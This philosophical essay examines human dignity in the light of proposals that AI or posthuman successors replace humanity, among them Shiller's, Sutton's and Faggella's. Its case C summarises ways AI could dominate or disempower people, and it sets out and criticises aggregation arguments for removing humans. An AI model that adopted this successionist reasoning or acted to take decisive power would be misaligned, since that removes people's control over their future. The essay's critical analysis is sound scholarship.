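# Human dignity and proposals to replace people: consent, small or copyable contributions, and duties to nonhumans and future persons

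## What human dignity means and what it is said to forbid

Human dignity is the idea that every person has a worth that they don't have to earn and cannot lose, and that limits what others may do to them. Philosophers and theologians have argued about it for centuries. Lawyers have based human rights on it since the Second World War, and the people who write rules for artificial intelligence have recently adopted it too.

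Some writers propose, or are at least willing to accept, a future in which people are replaced by other beings, such as artificial minds or humans so altered that they would count as something new. These beings might be happier or more capable than people, and there might be vastly more of them. Someone who believes in human dignity will probably feel that this is not enough to justify the change, but that feeling is hard to apply to a detailed proposal without knowing what dignity means and what it rules out. "Dignity" has several meanings, and a plan to replace people can clearly violate dignity in one sense but hardly affect it in another.

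### Price and dignity

Most modern accounts go back to a passage by Immanuel Kant in the *Groundwork* of 1785, a short book that Thomas Kingsmill Abbott put into English as *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. Kant pictures a "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings who live under common laws and treat one another as ends. In that kingdom, he writes, everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price has an equivalent, and the equivalent can take its place. A thing with dignity stands above all price and "admits of no equivalent". (Abbott's word is "value". "Price" comes from the newer translation quoted by Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, and it makes the point better.)

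A jeweller who ruins a customer's watch can make up for it by handing over another of the same make, but a hospital whose carelessness kills a patient cannot make up for the death by pointing to a healthy birth on the next ward, even if the baby will have the longer and happier life.

Kant recognises two sorts of price. Things that serve common human wants, such as skill and diligence at work, have a market price. Things that please our taste without answering a need, such as wit or a lively imagination, have what Abbott translates as a "fancy value". Kant reserves dignity for morality, and for humanity so far as it is capable of morality. A rational being can act on laws that it gives to itself and could will for everyone. Kant calls this capacity autonomy and makes it the basis of dignity in human beings and in every other rational nature.

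A few pages earlier, Kant states the rule that goes with this picture, which philosophers now call the formula of humanity. One is to treat humanity, in oneself as much as in others, "in every case as an end withal, never as means only". The word "only" matters because Kant does not object to every use of a person as a means, such as a passenger's use of a bus driver to get to work. He objects to using someone without treating them as a person with ends of their own. In his example, a man borrows money on a promise that he knows he will not keep. Kant argues that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated like this. The scheme works only as long as the lender does not know what it is.

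Kant applies this formula to "man and generally any rational being", so "humanity" here does not mean the human species. The formula protects any being with a rational nature, and being born human adds no protection by itself.

The rule requires some things as well as forbidding others. Kant tests it on four cases. Suicide and the lying promise breach strict duties, which allow no exceptions for what a person happens to want. The other two cases concern a man who neglects his talents and a man who never helps anybody. Kant concedes that humanity could survive such people, but says that someone who takes others seriously as ends will also try to further their ends as far as possible. His idea of dignity therefore includes something to promote as well as something to respect.

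Kant distinguishes ends that an action is meant to bring about from ends that already exist, and he counts persons among the latter. A person as such is therefore something "we must never act against" rather than something to promote. He also describes a person as an end "for which no other can be substituted". Both remarks matter for proposals to replace people. If persons were goods that one ought to produce, producing ten thousand more might make up for the loss of one. For Kant, a person limits what one may do in pursuit of one's projects, and producing more people does not remove that limit.

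### Constraint, aggregation and moral status

Moral philosophers call a limit of this kind a constraint because it restricts what anyone may do to someone, even when breaching it would produce a better total result. Suppose a class will not settle until the teacher punishes somebody for a broken window. She knows that the other children would gladly see one particular boy blamed, and that he did not do it. Punishing him would give twenty-nine children a peaceful afternoon and him a bad one. She still may not do it, and most people would think less of her if she even weighed the benefit to the class against the harm to him.

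Aggregation means adding up benefits and harms across individuals and judging by the total. This is often reasonable. A council choosing between two sites for a bus stop does well to pick the one with the lower total walking time for residents, even if one of them has to walk further. Hardly anybody rejects aggregation in every case. People disagree about whether it is ever ruled out, and those who believe in constraints think it sometimes is.

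Moral status is the standing of a being whose interests or claims count for its own sake. Leaving a borrowed dog out in the rain all winter wrongs the dog, whatever its owner thinks, whereas leaving out a borrowed bicycle wrongs only the bicycle's owner. Dignity in Kant's sense is much stronger than moral status, because a being can have moral status even if people may weigh its interests against other interests. Most people think of dogs this way, although Swiss law recognizes the dignity of animals.

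### Four things the word can mean

In its most familiar sense, "dignity" means inherent worth, the worth someone has just by being a person. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, call this intrinsic dignity. They contrast it with the dignity that varies from person to person: that of an aristocrat who acts as his rank requires, a well-mannered guest, or someone who has behaved admirably.

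Kantians disagree about what kind of thing inherent worth is, and whether it gives rise to a constraint depends on the answer. In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader argues that the significance of humanity is deontological (a matter of what one must and may do) rather than axiological (a matter of how good things are). He would rather speak of humanity's status than its value. On that reading, dignity yields a constraint directly.

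Hanna and Kazim take human dignity to be an infinite value. They model it on Georg Cantor's transfinite numbers, so that no amount of money, pleasure or satisfied preference could add up to the worth of one person. They also write that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one.

If each person's value is an infinite cardinal number κ, two persons are worth exactly as much as one, because n × κ = κ for any whole number n from 1 upwards. One could instead rank outcomes first by how many persons survive and consult everything else only to break ties. Then saving two would be better than saving one, and no amount of pleasure would outweigh a life. But on this ranking alone, a surgeon should kill a healthy patient whose organs could save two others. Hanna and Kazim would reject that because they also hold that nobody may ever treat a person as a mere means. Infinite value contributes nothing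 to this objection, which seems to me to count in favour of Bader's formulation.

Equal rank is a different idea with an older root. Ulgen recounts in *AI and the Crisis of the Self* that Roman *dignitas* set people of high standing apart from the common people. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that the modern concept keeps the notion of high rank but extends it to everyone, so that each person now has roughly the standing of a noble. High rank brings protections that constrain what others may do. For instance, they may not strike the person who holds it, and they must hear that person out before passing judgment. But rank is comparative. Giving all people the same high rank denies that any of them stands below the rest, and leaves open what to think of a newcomer who claims to stand above them all.

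Some people use "dignity" to mean a claim to respectful treatment, which Ulgen, a scholar of international law, separates from dignity as status. She asks that people's dealings with technology not diminish their autonomy or their capacity to reason. This too is a constraint, but on how one person or institution treats another. An official can breach it without injuring anyone, by refusing to explain a machine's decision. A plan to remove people might satisfy every rule of this kind if it were courteous and well explained.

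The political theorist George Kateb uses "dignity" for both the equal status of individuals and the special stature he thinks humanity has among living things because of what only human beings can do. By itself, this stature is only a value to preserve or promote. No individual holds it, so someone could try to protect it at an individual's expense, and Kateb needs the equal status of each person to rule that out. The belief in humanity's special stature could also become harder to defend, since Rueda and colleagues expect research on animal minds, and perhaps on AI, to strengthen the objections to the belief that humans are essentially superior to everything else.

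### How dignity entered law and Catholic teaching

Green points out in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* that the 1919 Covenant of the League of Nations aimed at peace and security and did not mention dignity. After the Second World War, the founders of the United Nations put the word near the top of their Charter. In the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the General Assembly named the inherent dignity and equal rights of "all members of the human family" as the foundation of freedom, justice and peace, and in Article 1 it declared that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.

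A year later, West Germany's Basic Law went further. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and obliges every state authority to respect and protect it. German judges can apply this as a rule, and in 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on it to overturn a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. Legislators elsewhere have been less exact. Rueda and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act mentions "dignity" six times, as a value and as a right, but never defines it.

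The fullest recent religious statement is *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), which the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith spent five years drafting. It tries to clear up the confusion by distinguishing four senses of dignity. Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and God wills, creates and loves them, and nothing can cancel it. People can lose moral dignity by doing evil. Social dignity concerns living conditions, and existential dignity concerns how someone experiences their own life, which illness or addiction may make feel unbearable. These last senses come in degrees, so they describe things a society can improve. Only ontological dignity matches the inherent worth discussed above.

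The Dicastery's argument that dignity is intrinsic is useful even to readers who do not share its theology. If other people conferred dignity on someone for their gifts or qualities, they could also withdraw it. The Dicastery therefore rejects the proposal to speak of "personal" dignity and reserve it for those capable of reasoning, which would exclude the unborn, some dependent old people and some people with mental disabilities. The only prerequisite it accepts for dignity is membership in the human species.

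This is closer to Kant than it looks, though it may contradict him on artificial minds. The Dicastery also keeps the classical definition of a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature", and it explains that someone who cannot exercise the capacities of that nature still has it. Reason therefore still matters, as part of the kind of being one is. The Dicastery reserves the word "dignity" for humans but insists that other creatures have a value of their own.

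The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) applies this teaching to AI. It warns that drawing too close a parallel between human intelligence and AI risks valuing people by the work they can do. It also adopts Pope Francis's test that new technologies are sound so far as they help people respect human dignity and "increase its expression" in every part of life. Respecting dignity is a constraint, while increasing its expression is a goal that can be met to different degrees, and a technology might do well on one and badly on the other. The document rules out any violation of human dignity for the sake of efficiency.

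Pope Leo XIV has since written an encyclical on the subject, one of the weightier forms of papal teaching. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers.

### The charge that the word is empty

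Some critics doubt that dignity is a useful concept. In a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial titled "Dignity is a useless concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity either restate something more precise, chiefly respect for persons and their autonomy, or add nothing. The psychologist Steven Pinker added in "The Stupidity of Dignity", published in *The New Republic* in 2008, that people routinely trade dignity for other goods, as when a patient accepts a humiliating examination for the sake of her health.

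Pinker's patient gives up composure and privacy when she is examined, but she keeps her worth as a person, and a doctor who treated her as a lesser being would be doing something wrong. Pinker therefore shows that one of the things called dignity can be traded for other goods. This would undermine Kant's claim that dignity has no equivalent if Kant were discussing the same thing, but his claim is about a person's worth.

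Rueda and his twelve co-authors bring the complaint into AI ethics. They note that writers have invoked dignity both for and against care robots for the elderly, and are similarly split over sex robots, with some citing the sexual life of disabled people and others the dignity of women. They think people often use the word to stir up feeling instead of making an argument, or in place of more concrete concerns such as discrimination or the loss of autonomy. They also point out that if intrinsic dignity is inviolable, no weapon or machine can threaten it, so the common complaint that AI endangers human dignity makes little sense. They offer a good, charitable reading of that complaint: people who protest a violation most likely mean that someone treated a person as having no dignity.

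Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, reads the article as a call to stop using the word "dignity". This overstates the position of Rueda and colleagues, who mainly criticized loose and unspecific uses of it. His best reply is that the way to deal with a complex word is to define it, and that their own classification of its senses shows how. He also defends the word's political role, arguing that diplomats adopted it to help prevent atrocities and that anyone who wants to discard it should first have a tested substitute.

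That is a reason to keep the word in treaties, but it gives little help to someone who must decide whether a particular proposal violates anything. Green's further suggestion, that critics of dignity undermine the rights that allow them to speak, is also hasty, because a person can value those rights for other reasons.

Hanna and Kazim try to refute the sceptic outright by asking whether he could rationally consent to summary execution merely because of his skin colour or religion. They say he will answer no, and that any sufficient reason he gives will amount to an appeal to his own dignity. This is not obvious, because he might answer that he wants to go on living and that such killings spread terror, which are reasons that a believer in pure aggregation can accept. His refusal shows that he has something to lose, but not that what he would lose has no equivalent.

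One way to test whether dignity is only a proxy for autonomy and harm is to drop the word and speak only of those two. Both come in amounts, so a planner who cares about nothing else can ask whether a small loss of autonomy in one place would secure a larger gain in another, or whether many happy successors would outweigh the harm to the people they displace. Someone who believes in dignity denies that such a gain, however large, would by itself settle the matter. To express that denial in terms of autonomy and harm, one has to add a constraint, which reintroduces the idea of dignity under another name.

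### A working definition

From here on, human dignity means an inherent worth that every person has equally, that nobody has to earn, and that has no equivalent it could be exchanged for. This definition includes the equality that Waldron stresses and Bader's reading of dignity as a status that limits what others may do. Good manners, decent living conditions and the stature of the species also matter, but this report will call them by those names rather than dignity.

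The definition does not specify what gives a person this worth. Candidates include Kant's autonomy, the image of God, and the living human body with its capacities, on which Hanna and Kazim insist. These accounts differ on who is a person, most sharply over a being that can reason but was never born. The definition also leaves open how strict the constraint is. Some who accept it would allow breaking it to prevent a catastrophe, and others would not. The definition is compatible with saving the greater number when no constraint applies, as when a lifeboat can reach either two swimmers or one. Because it concerns persons one at a time, it does not immediately settle how to judge a future in which no people are left but nobody has wronged any particular person.

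## What a replacement proposal would do, and to whom

"Replacing people" can mean killing them, outliving them, taking over their work, or turning them into something else. Because dignity belongs to each person individually, a judgement about any of these has to begin with what happens to each person and who does it. From here on, "replacement" means any change after which other beings hold the place, resources or power that people held, whether or not anybody dies. The "successor" is the being or population that takes their place.

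### Four test cases

Most proposals resemble one of four simplified cases, or mix several of them.

- Case A: someone kills people, or sterilises them against their will, to free resources for artificial minds.
- Case B: everyone alive agrees to have no children and leaves the world to artificial heirs.
- Case C: people live on, but AI systems hold all decisive power and do all the valued work, and nobody asked the people whether they wanted this.
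- Case D: people alter their bodies and brains, or upload their minds to computers, until no biological humans remain.

If the agent in case A sterilises everyone and kills nobody, the population figures would not distinguish case A from case B. In both, births stop and the last human being dies about a century later. The people who lived through it would know the difference, because in case A somebody used their bodies to make room for others, while in case B they made the decision themselves. The only ones who miss out in case B are children who will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong a child by not conceiving it.

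In case C nobody dies, and the population might even grow, but people lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. It also summarises three mechanisms that the philosopher Adam Bales has described: AI systems might dominate people, deprive them of the power to get what they want, or simply play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Case C needs only the last. It could come about through thousands of separate decisions to hand over a task because a machine does it better, with nobody intending the result.

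People in case D may not survive the changes they make to themselves, and some people will refuse to change. If the altered majority waits for the refusers to die childless, case D ends much like case B, but without the agreement. If the majority removes them, case D becomes case A.

### Who proposes what

None of the texts discussed below openly calls for case A. The closest any comes is a second-hand report in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), which quotes Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, as saying that he often comes across AI workers who think "it would be good to wipe out people". Lanier does not name them.

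The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is a careful academic defence of Case B. Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that we could leave out the faults that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. He then adds what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are.

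Shiller supports the principle with an example that most readers will accept. It would be wrong to wreck the climate for a modest economic gain, even though nobody in the wrecked world could claim that the policy had made them worse off, since a different policy would have led to different people being born. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a worse future over a better one. He sees no good ground for thinking that we have a reason to avoid worse futures but none to seek better ones. Human lives fall well short of the best possible, and they use a great deal of land and energy. He concludes that once we can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives, and sustain them more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give those creatures the resources.

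Shiller's conditions distinguish his proposal from case A. He rules out suicide and forcing the change on people now alive. He has in mind generations that shrink or that raise artificial children instead of biological ones, and he says the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial progeny. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do as a species, but not that anyone has a duty to take part or that anyone may stop a couple from having children. If he means this, he would have no complaint against a small community of contented dissenters who kept humanity going indefinitely. He would even allow a token human population for the sake of diversity.

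In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher offers a more personal motive for having artificial offspring. He argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. This is a reason to have artificial offspring, but not to forgo biological children. A commenter on the essay *Alignment and succession* imagines someone who finds their own AI so compassionate and intelligent that they choose it as a descendant instead of having children. If many people made this choice for private reasons, they would bring about case B without anyone having planned it.

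In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) regard human extinction as a loss to the universe and want successors mainly as a fallback. They picture a slow threat, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that leaves time to build humanoid robots. Each robot would observe a particular person and reproduce their voice, knowledge, affections and tastes. An algorithm would help choose which human traits to pass on. The robots might well not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think an Earth with such robots would keep part of its value, and the robots might one day restart biological life.

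In this plan the successors displace nobody, because the robots take over only after disease or heat has killed everyone. Someone who believes that a person has no equivalent can accept that, much as a dying couple can leave their home to a charity without supposing that the charity makes up for their deaths. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, Erler (2024) calls it an insurance policy and raises the worry that the effort might be better used to prevent the extinction.

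The roboticist Hans Moravec's view is harder to classify. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives two descriptions of the same event. Depending on one's point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

In the talk, Moravec also predicted that robots would take over all primary industry, and he proposed taxing robot companies to support people and lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He called this the comfortable retirement of the "original-model human race". People would do no necessary work, but they would keep the vote, which he would not extend to robots, and use it to defend their pensions. This plan is not case C as long as people's votes can change something.

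A year later he told *Wired*, in an interview archived by Elon University, that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison is fair as far as the parents are concerned, since they would have died anyway, but it leaves out the human grandchildren whom ordinary parents expect to have and who would never be born.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), offers a forecast more than a plan. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He argued from four premises: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things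 around will over time gain resources and power.

Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly, and he has separate reasons for welcoming it. He thinks humanity's record is poor, and he sees designed intelligence as the latest of four great stages of the universe, after dust, stars and life. In his talk abstract *The future of AI*, he suggests that people who see AI this way should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

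Patel accepted the four steps but asked what kind of change this would be, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. Sutton's argument covers cases C and D equally. Later in the conversation, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which would exclude case C as defined above, but he did not explain how people could refuse a change he had argued was inevitable.

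Dan Faggella, who runs a market research company, has done most to popularise the phrase "worthy successor", which he uses for an AI that ought to take over from us. Sigal Samuel attended his symposium in New York in September 2025, as did staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. She described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it, and suggested that we should let AI carry the flame further if it can. Some who share this outlook add the condition that the AI be conscious. Faggella titled his podcast interview with the British astronomer Martin Rees *Martin Rees - If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

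A torch has a price in Kant's sense, because a better torch can take its place. Anyone who uses the image therefore treats what matters about people as something they carry and could pass on, which a believer in dignity denies. The image also leaves open how one torch gives way to the next, so it fits a massacre as well as a peaceful handover. At the drinks afterwards, Samuel's companions had different views about the fate of humans. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI but expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

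### Surviving a change and being copied

Whether case D kills anyone depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing. A woman who gets a hip replacement, then a hearing implant, and then an implant for her failing memory is plainly the same woman. But if a company scans her brain, runs the data on a computer and cremates her body, it is far from clear that she still exists.

One influential answer is that a person lasts as long as there is enough psychological continuity. Erler, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes this as a sufficiently robust chain of connections between someone's beliefs, desires, memories and other mental states at different times. The chain can survive sleep, and also great change if the change is gradual. A man of eighty may share few opinions with the boy he was at ten, but he shares many with himself at seventy-nine, and the same is true of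 each earlier year.

Uploading complicates this answer because computers can run the same program twice. Torres argues that a self cannot be duplicated. If a copy in France and a copy in China were both you, you would be in two places at once, and if one of them died, you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that an uploaded mind would not be you, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading an expensive form of suicide.

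The argument shows only that two copies in different places are different from each other, so they cannot both be you. It leaves open whether a single upload could be you if nobody made a second. Someone might say that you survive as the upload provided there is no rival, but then your survival would depend on whether a technician had made another copy elsewhere, which is strange. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued instead that what we have reason to care about is the continuity itself, and that having a replica could be about as good as ordinary survival even if the replica is not, strictly speaking, you.

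Few people would find this comforting in the clinic. Suppose that on Friday the scan succeeds and the copy wakes up, but the machine for disposing of originals fails, and the staff ask the patient to come back on Monday. If she would be losing her life on Monday, she would also have been losing it on Friday had the machine worked. So a useful test for case D is whether the procedure could have left the original alive alongside the result. If it could, it is natural to say that a copy has taken someone's place. The case for survival is much stronger when parts change one at a time within a single conscious life, because there is never a second candidate for being the original person. Lavazza and Vilaça mention swapping neurons for silicon chips one by one, though they suspect that the technical obstacles are insurmountable. A convinced follower of Parfit will reject the test as addressing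 the wrong question.

The robots Lavazza and Vilaça propose do poorly by almost any standard. They would receive a person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, along with character traits inferred from the person's history. Nothing would be transferred directly from the brain. An actor who had studied all the person's letters and home videos might know as much. Erler points out that if mental states consist only in the functions they perform, we might survive even as machines with no inner experience. He does not find that assumption persuasive, and he doubts that such survival would be worth having. He asks how many of us would accept extra years as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, in exchange for extraordinary skill at chess or the piano.

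Erler also distinguishes "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but its members live on in another form, from the ordinary "malignant" kind. Case D is benign only if people survive the process. If they don't, they have died, and the agreement they signed beforehand was for something other than what happened to them.

### The dispute over the word "successionism"

Successionism usually means the view that artificial minds should, or may rightly, take over from humanity. In the newsletter article *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the label makes the supporters of replacement look like a smaller group than they are. It leaves out the many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism but still want our species to give way to "posthumans", provided that these are transformed versions of ourselves. Torres considers both camps pro-extinctionist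 and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is best.

Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from letting that species replace humanity. Someone who accepts only the first holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is hopeless in practice, because posthumans would run everything and could put the resources that ordinary humans use to other purposes, and asks why they would keep ordinary humans around.

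This fear is reasonable, but it assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. People often treat their elderly parents better than that, and often treat other animals worse. The fear is also a prediction about what someone's plans would lead to, not a report of what that person wants. One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Amodei's sentence is about case D and leaves open what would happen to people who declined.

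Torres has a good point about the label "successionism." At the New York symposium, Vox's reporter also found transhumanists, who want to keep some version of humanity going but not in its present bodies, and posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. The label fits neither group well. It is clearer to keep "successionism" for the belief that artificial minds should take over, and to use "replacement" for the whole range.

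Some writers believe that descent makes the moral difference. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts two ways cleverer beings might replace chimps. In the first, the chimps slowly evolve into them, as our own ancestors did. In the second, the chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Most readers will feel that something went wrong in the second story. But descent is not the only difference between the two, because the llamas also sterilise the chimps. If clever descendants sterilised their less clever cousins, being related to them would hardly excuse it.

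### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) examines why people find the idea attractive and sets aside whether it is true. Kulveit argues that it relieves a painful tension. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they want to think of themselves as good. They also dread becoming obsolete, prefer to be on the winning side of history, and have learned from two centuries of growing prosperity that technology usually helps. Seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir removes this discomfort by making its builders heroes in a story that ends well.

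Kulveit thinks that people assemble such a story from ideas already in circulation. Some of these ideas make humanity look worse, for instance by emphasizing cruelty to animals. Others make the successor look better, by calling AI systems our children or comparing a preference for humans to racism. Still others make the outcome look like destiny. Moravec's mind children and Sutton's inevitable succession are both examples, and Kulveit quotes both men.

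Kulveit supports his explanation with well-chosen quotations but no survey or experiment, so it remains a plausible guess. One reader replied that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit granted that he should have used several ideologies as examples. Even if his explanation is correct, it would not show that successionism is false, since people can come to a true belief because it comforts them. He does think it is false, and an appendix lists some of his reasons, including that most people want their own children to inherit the future.

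### The argument from the sum

Behind many of these proposals is a simple piece of arithmetic. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. We can measure how well a life goes for the one who lives it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for them.
2. Artificial minds can have lives on this scale, and a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever has it.
3. One outcome is better than another if it contains a larger sum of wellbeing.
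4. The resources that keep people alive could instead keep a far larger number of artificial minds alive.
5. We should bring about the better outcome.

If 8 billion people each have a wellbeing of 50, their total wellbeing is 400 billion. If their resources would otherwise support a trillion artificial minds, each with a wellbeing of 1 and a life barely worth living, the minds' total would be a trillion. The argument therefore favours the minds by two and a half to one, although none of the people would want to swap lives with any of them.

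Without the fourth premise, the argument would not require removing anyone. If the minds could run on energy that people do not use, the best outcome would contain both populations, with a total wellbeing of 1.4 trillion. The argument requires removing people only if the resources they live on would produce more than 400 billion when used for the minds instead. If each mind has a wellbeing of 1, the resources that sustain one person must be able to sustain more than fifty minds.

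Shiller wants better lives, and more of them for the same resources, so his case does not depend on huge numbers of poor lives. If 8 billion artificial minds had a wellbeing of 90 each, the total would rise to 720 billion and the average from 50 to 90. A critic who rejects the trillion minds because their lives are so poor, and judges by the average instead, therefore still has to answer Shiller. According to a similar argument for case D, people should become posthuman because that would be a better state to be in. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) names this the Posthuman Beneficence Argument and questions it.

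A believer in constraints will reject the fifth premise, because it places no limits on the means used. Suppose that the successors' supporters make room for the trillion minds by killing everyone, and that the terror and pain come to minus 50 for each of 8 billion people. Counting this harm lowers the total from a trillion to 600 billion, which is still more than the 400 billion there would have been if everyone had been left in peace.

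### Defending one case and concluding another

Because the sum does not depend on how people are replaced, it is easy to argue for a gentle replacement and end up believing in a violent one. The argument often starts from the claim that people may choose to have no children, or to change their bodies beyond recognition. If everyone did so, humanity would end and nobody would have been wronged. Those who reason this way conclude that the end of humanity is not wrong in itself, that what matters is how good the successors' lives are, and that if people are in the way of better lives, someone should remove them.

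Everything up to the last sentence concerns cases B and D, and even a firm believer in dignity might accept it. The last sentence concerns case A. If a man gives his house to a stranger, the stranger does not wrong him by living there, but it does not follow that the stranger may take the house by changing the locks while he is at work. The gift was acceptable because the owner agreed to it, and the last sentence drops the requirement that he agree.

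Kulveit compares a related slide to a motte and bailey, a castle whose defenders farmed an open yard and retreated to a fortified mound when attacked. The mound is the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable. The yard is the claim that whatever succession is likely to come if we do nothing will be good. An audience that agrees to the modest claim, imagining a wise humanity that has considered the matter for centuries, may then appear to have endorsed case C happening by the middle of this century.

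Critics make the mistake in the other direction when they assume that Shiller is refuted by showing that killing people to make room for machines would be monstrous. He rejects such killing too, so his proposal needs a separate answer.

We can tell which case a proposal belongs to by what happens to a woman who refuses. Under Shiller's conditions, she goes on to have children. In case C, nobody asks her, so her refusal makes no difference. In case D, she stays as she is, and the change is incomplete until she gives in or dies. In case A, somebody has to kill or sterilise her.

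## Whether greater total wellbeing can justify removing people

Defenders of case A would argue that greater total wellbeing justifies killing or sterilising people to make room for artificial minds. Philosophers have debated a smaller version of this replacement, involving pigs, since the nineteenth century.

### Replacing one happy animal with another

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen made fun of vegetarians who appealed to kindness. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, because without that demand nobody would breed pigs. Singer (2011), in the *Taking Life* chapter of *Practical Ethics*, calls this reasoning the replaceability argument. On this argument, a farmer who painlessly kills a contented pig takes away the pleasant life it had left, but he makes up for this loss if he then breeds another pig that lives just as pleasantly and would not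 otherwise have existed.

Whether a utilitarian has to accept this depends on whose wellbeing counts. On what Singer calls the total view, one should bring about the largest sum of wellbeing, even if the best way to do that is to create new beings. The prior existence view counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever one decides. Someone who holds the total view must agree with the farmer, at least in principle, because that view treats animals rather like receptacles for pleasure. Breaking a receptacle doesn't matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Singer warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure cannot exist apart from someone who feels it.

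He doesn't think the argument helps meat eaters much. It doesn't support factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit. It also has an implication its users don't want to accept. If creating happy lives is good, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can. Small animals need much less room and food than we do, so it would follow that we should eliminate almost all humans to make way for something like happy mice, which is case A with mice in place of machines.

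One could avoid this by adopting the prior existence view, but then it is hard to explain why a choice can be wrong when it leaves nobody worse off, as in Shiller's climate example. Singer discusses a woman who will have a child with a serious disability if she conceives now, and a different, healthy child if she waits three months. Most people think she should wait. Singer concludes that we must sometimes give weight to people who would exist only if we chose to create them, which brings us closer to accepting replacement.

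McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the example does not justify killing and replacing people. The woman will have one child either way, whereas someone who kills and replaces a person creates a new life instead of letting an existing one continue. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with bringing into existence someone who will live to 60. Both acts give somebody sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong.

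### Hart, Regan and the value of the container

Singer wanted to exempt people. He argued that a person knows she has a future and wants to live it, so killing her frustrates a desire, and somebody else's birth does not make up for that. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition of the book, doubted that a utilitarian could say this. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire can't outweigh it too.

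Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it achieves nothing by itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house. A new desire is like a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. New people's satisfied desires therefore cannot make up for the desire that the killer frustrated. But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so on this view even the happiest life leaves a small debit, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid that conclusion, Singer added a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences. A life can have it through such things as love, knowledge and happiness.

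According to McMahan, this addition brings Hart's problem back. If the second kind of value can outweigh frustrated desires, then the happiness of enough new people can outweigh one existing person's desire to go on living. If it cannot, the happiness in a child's life cannot outweigh the disappointments the child is bound to have, and nobody should have children.

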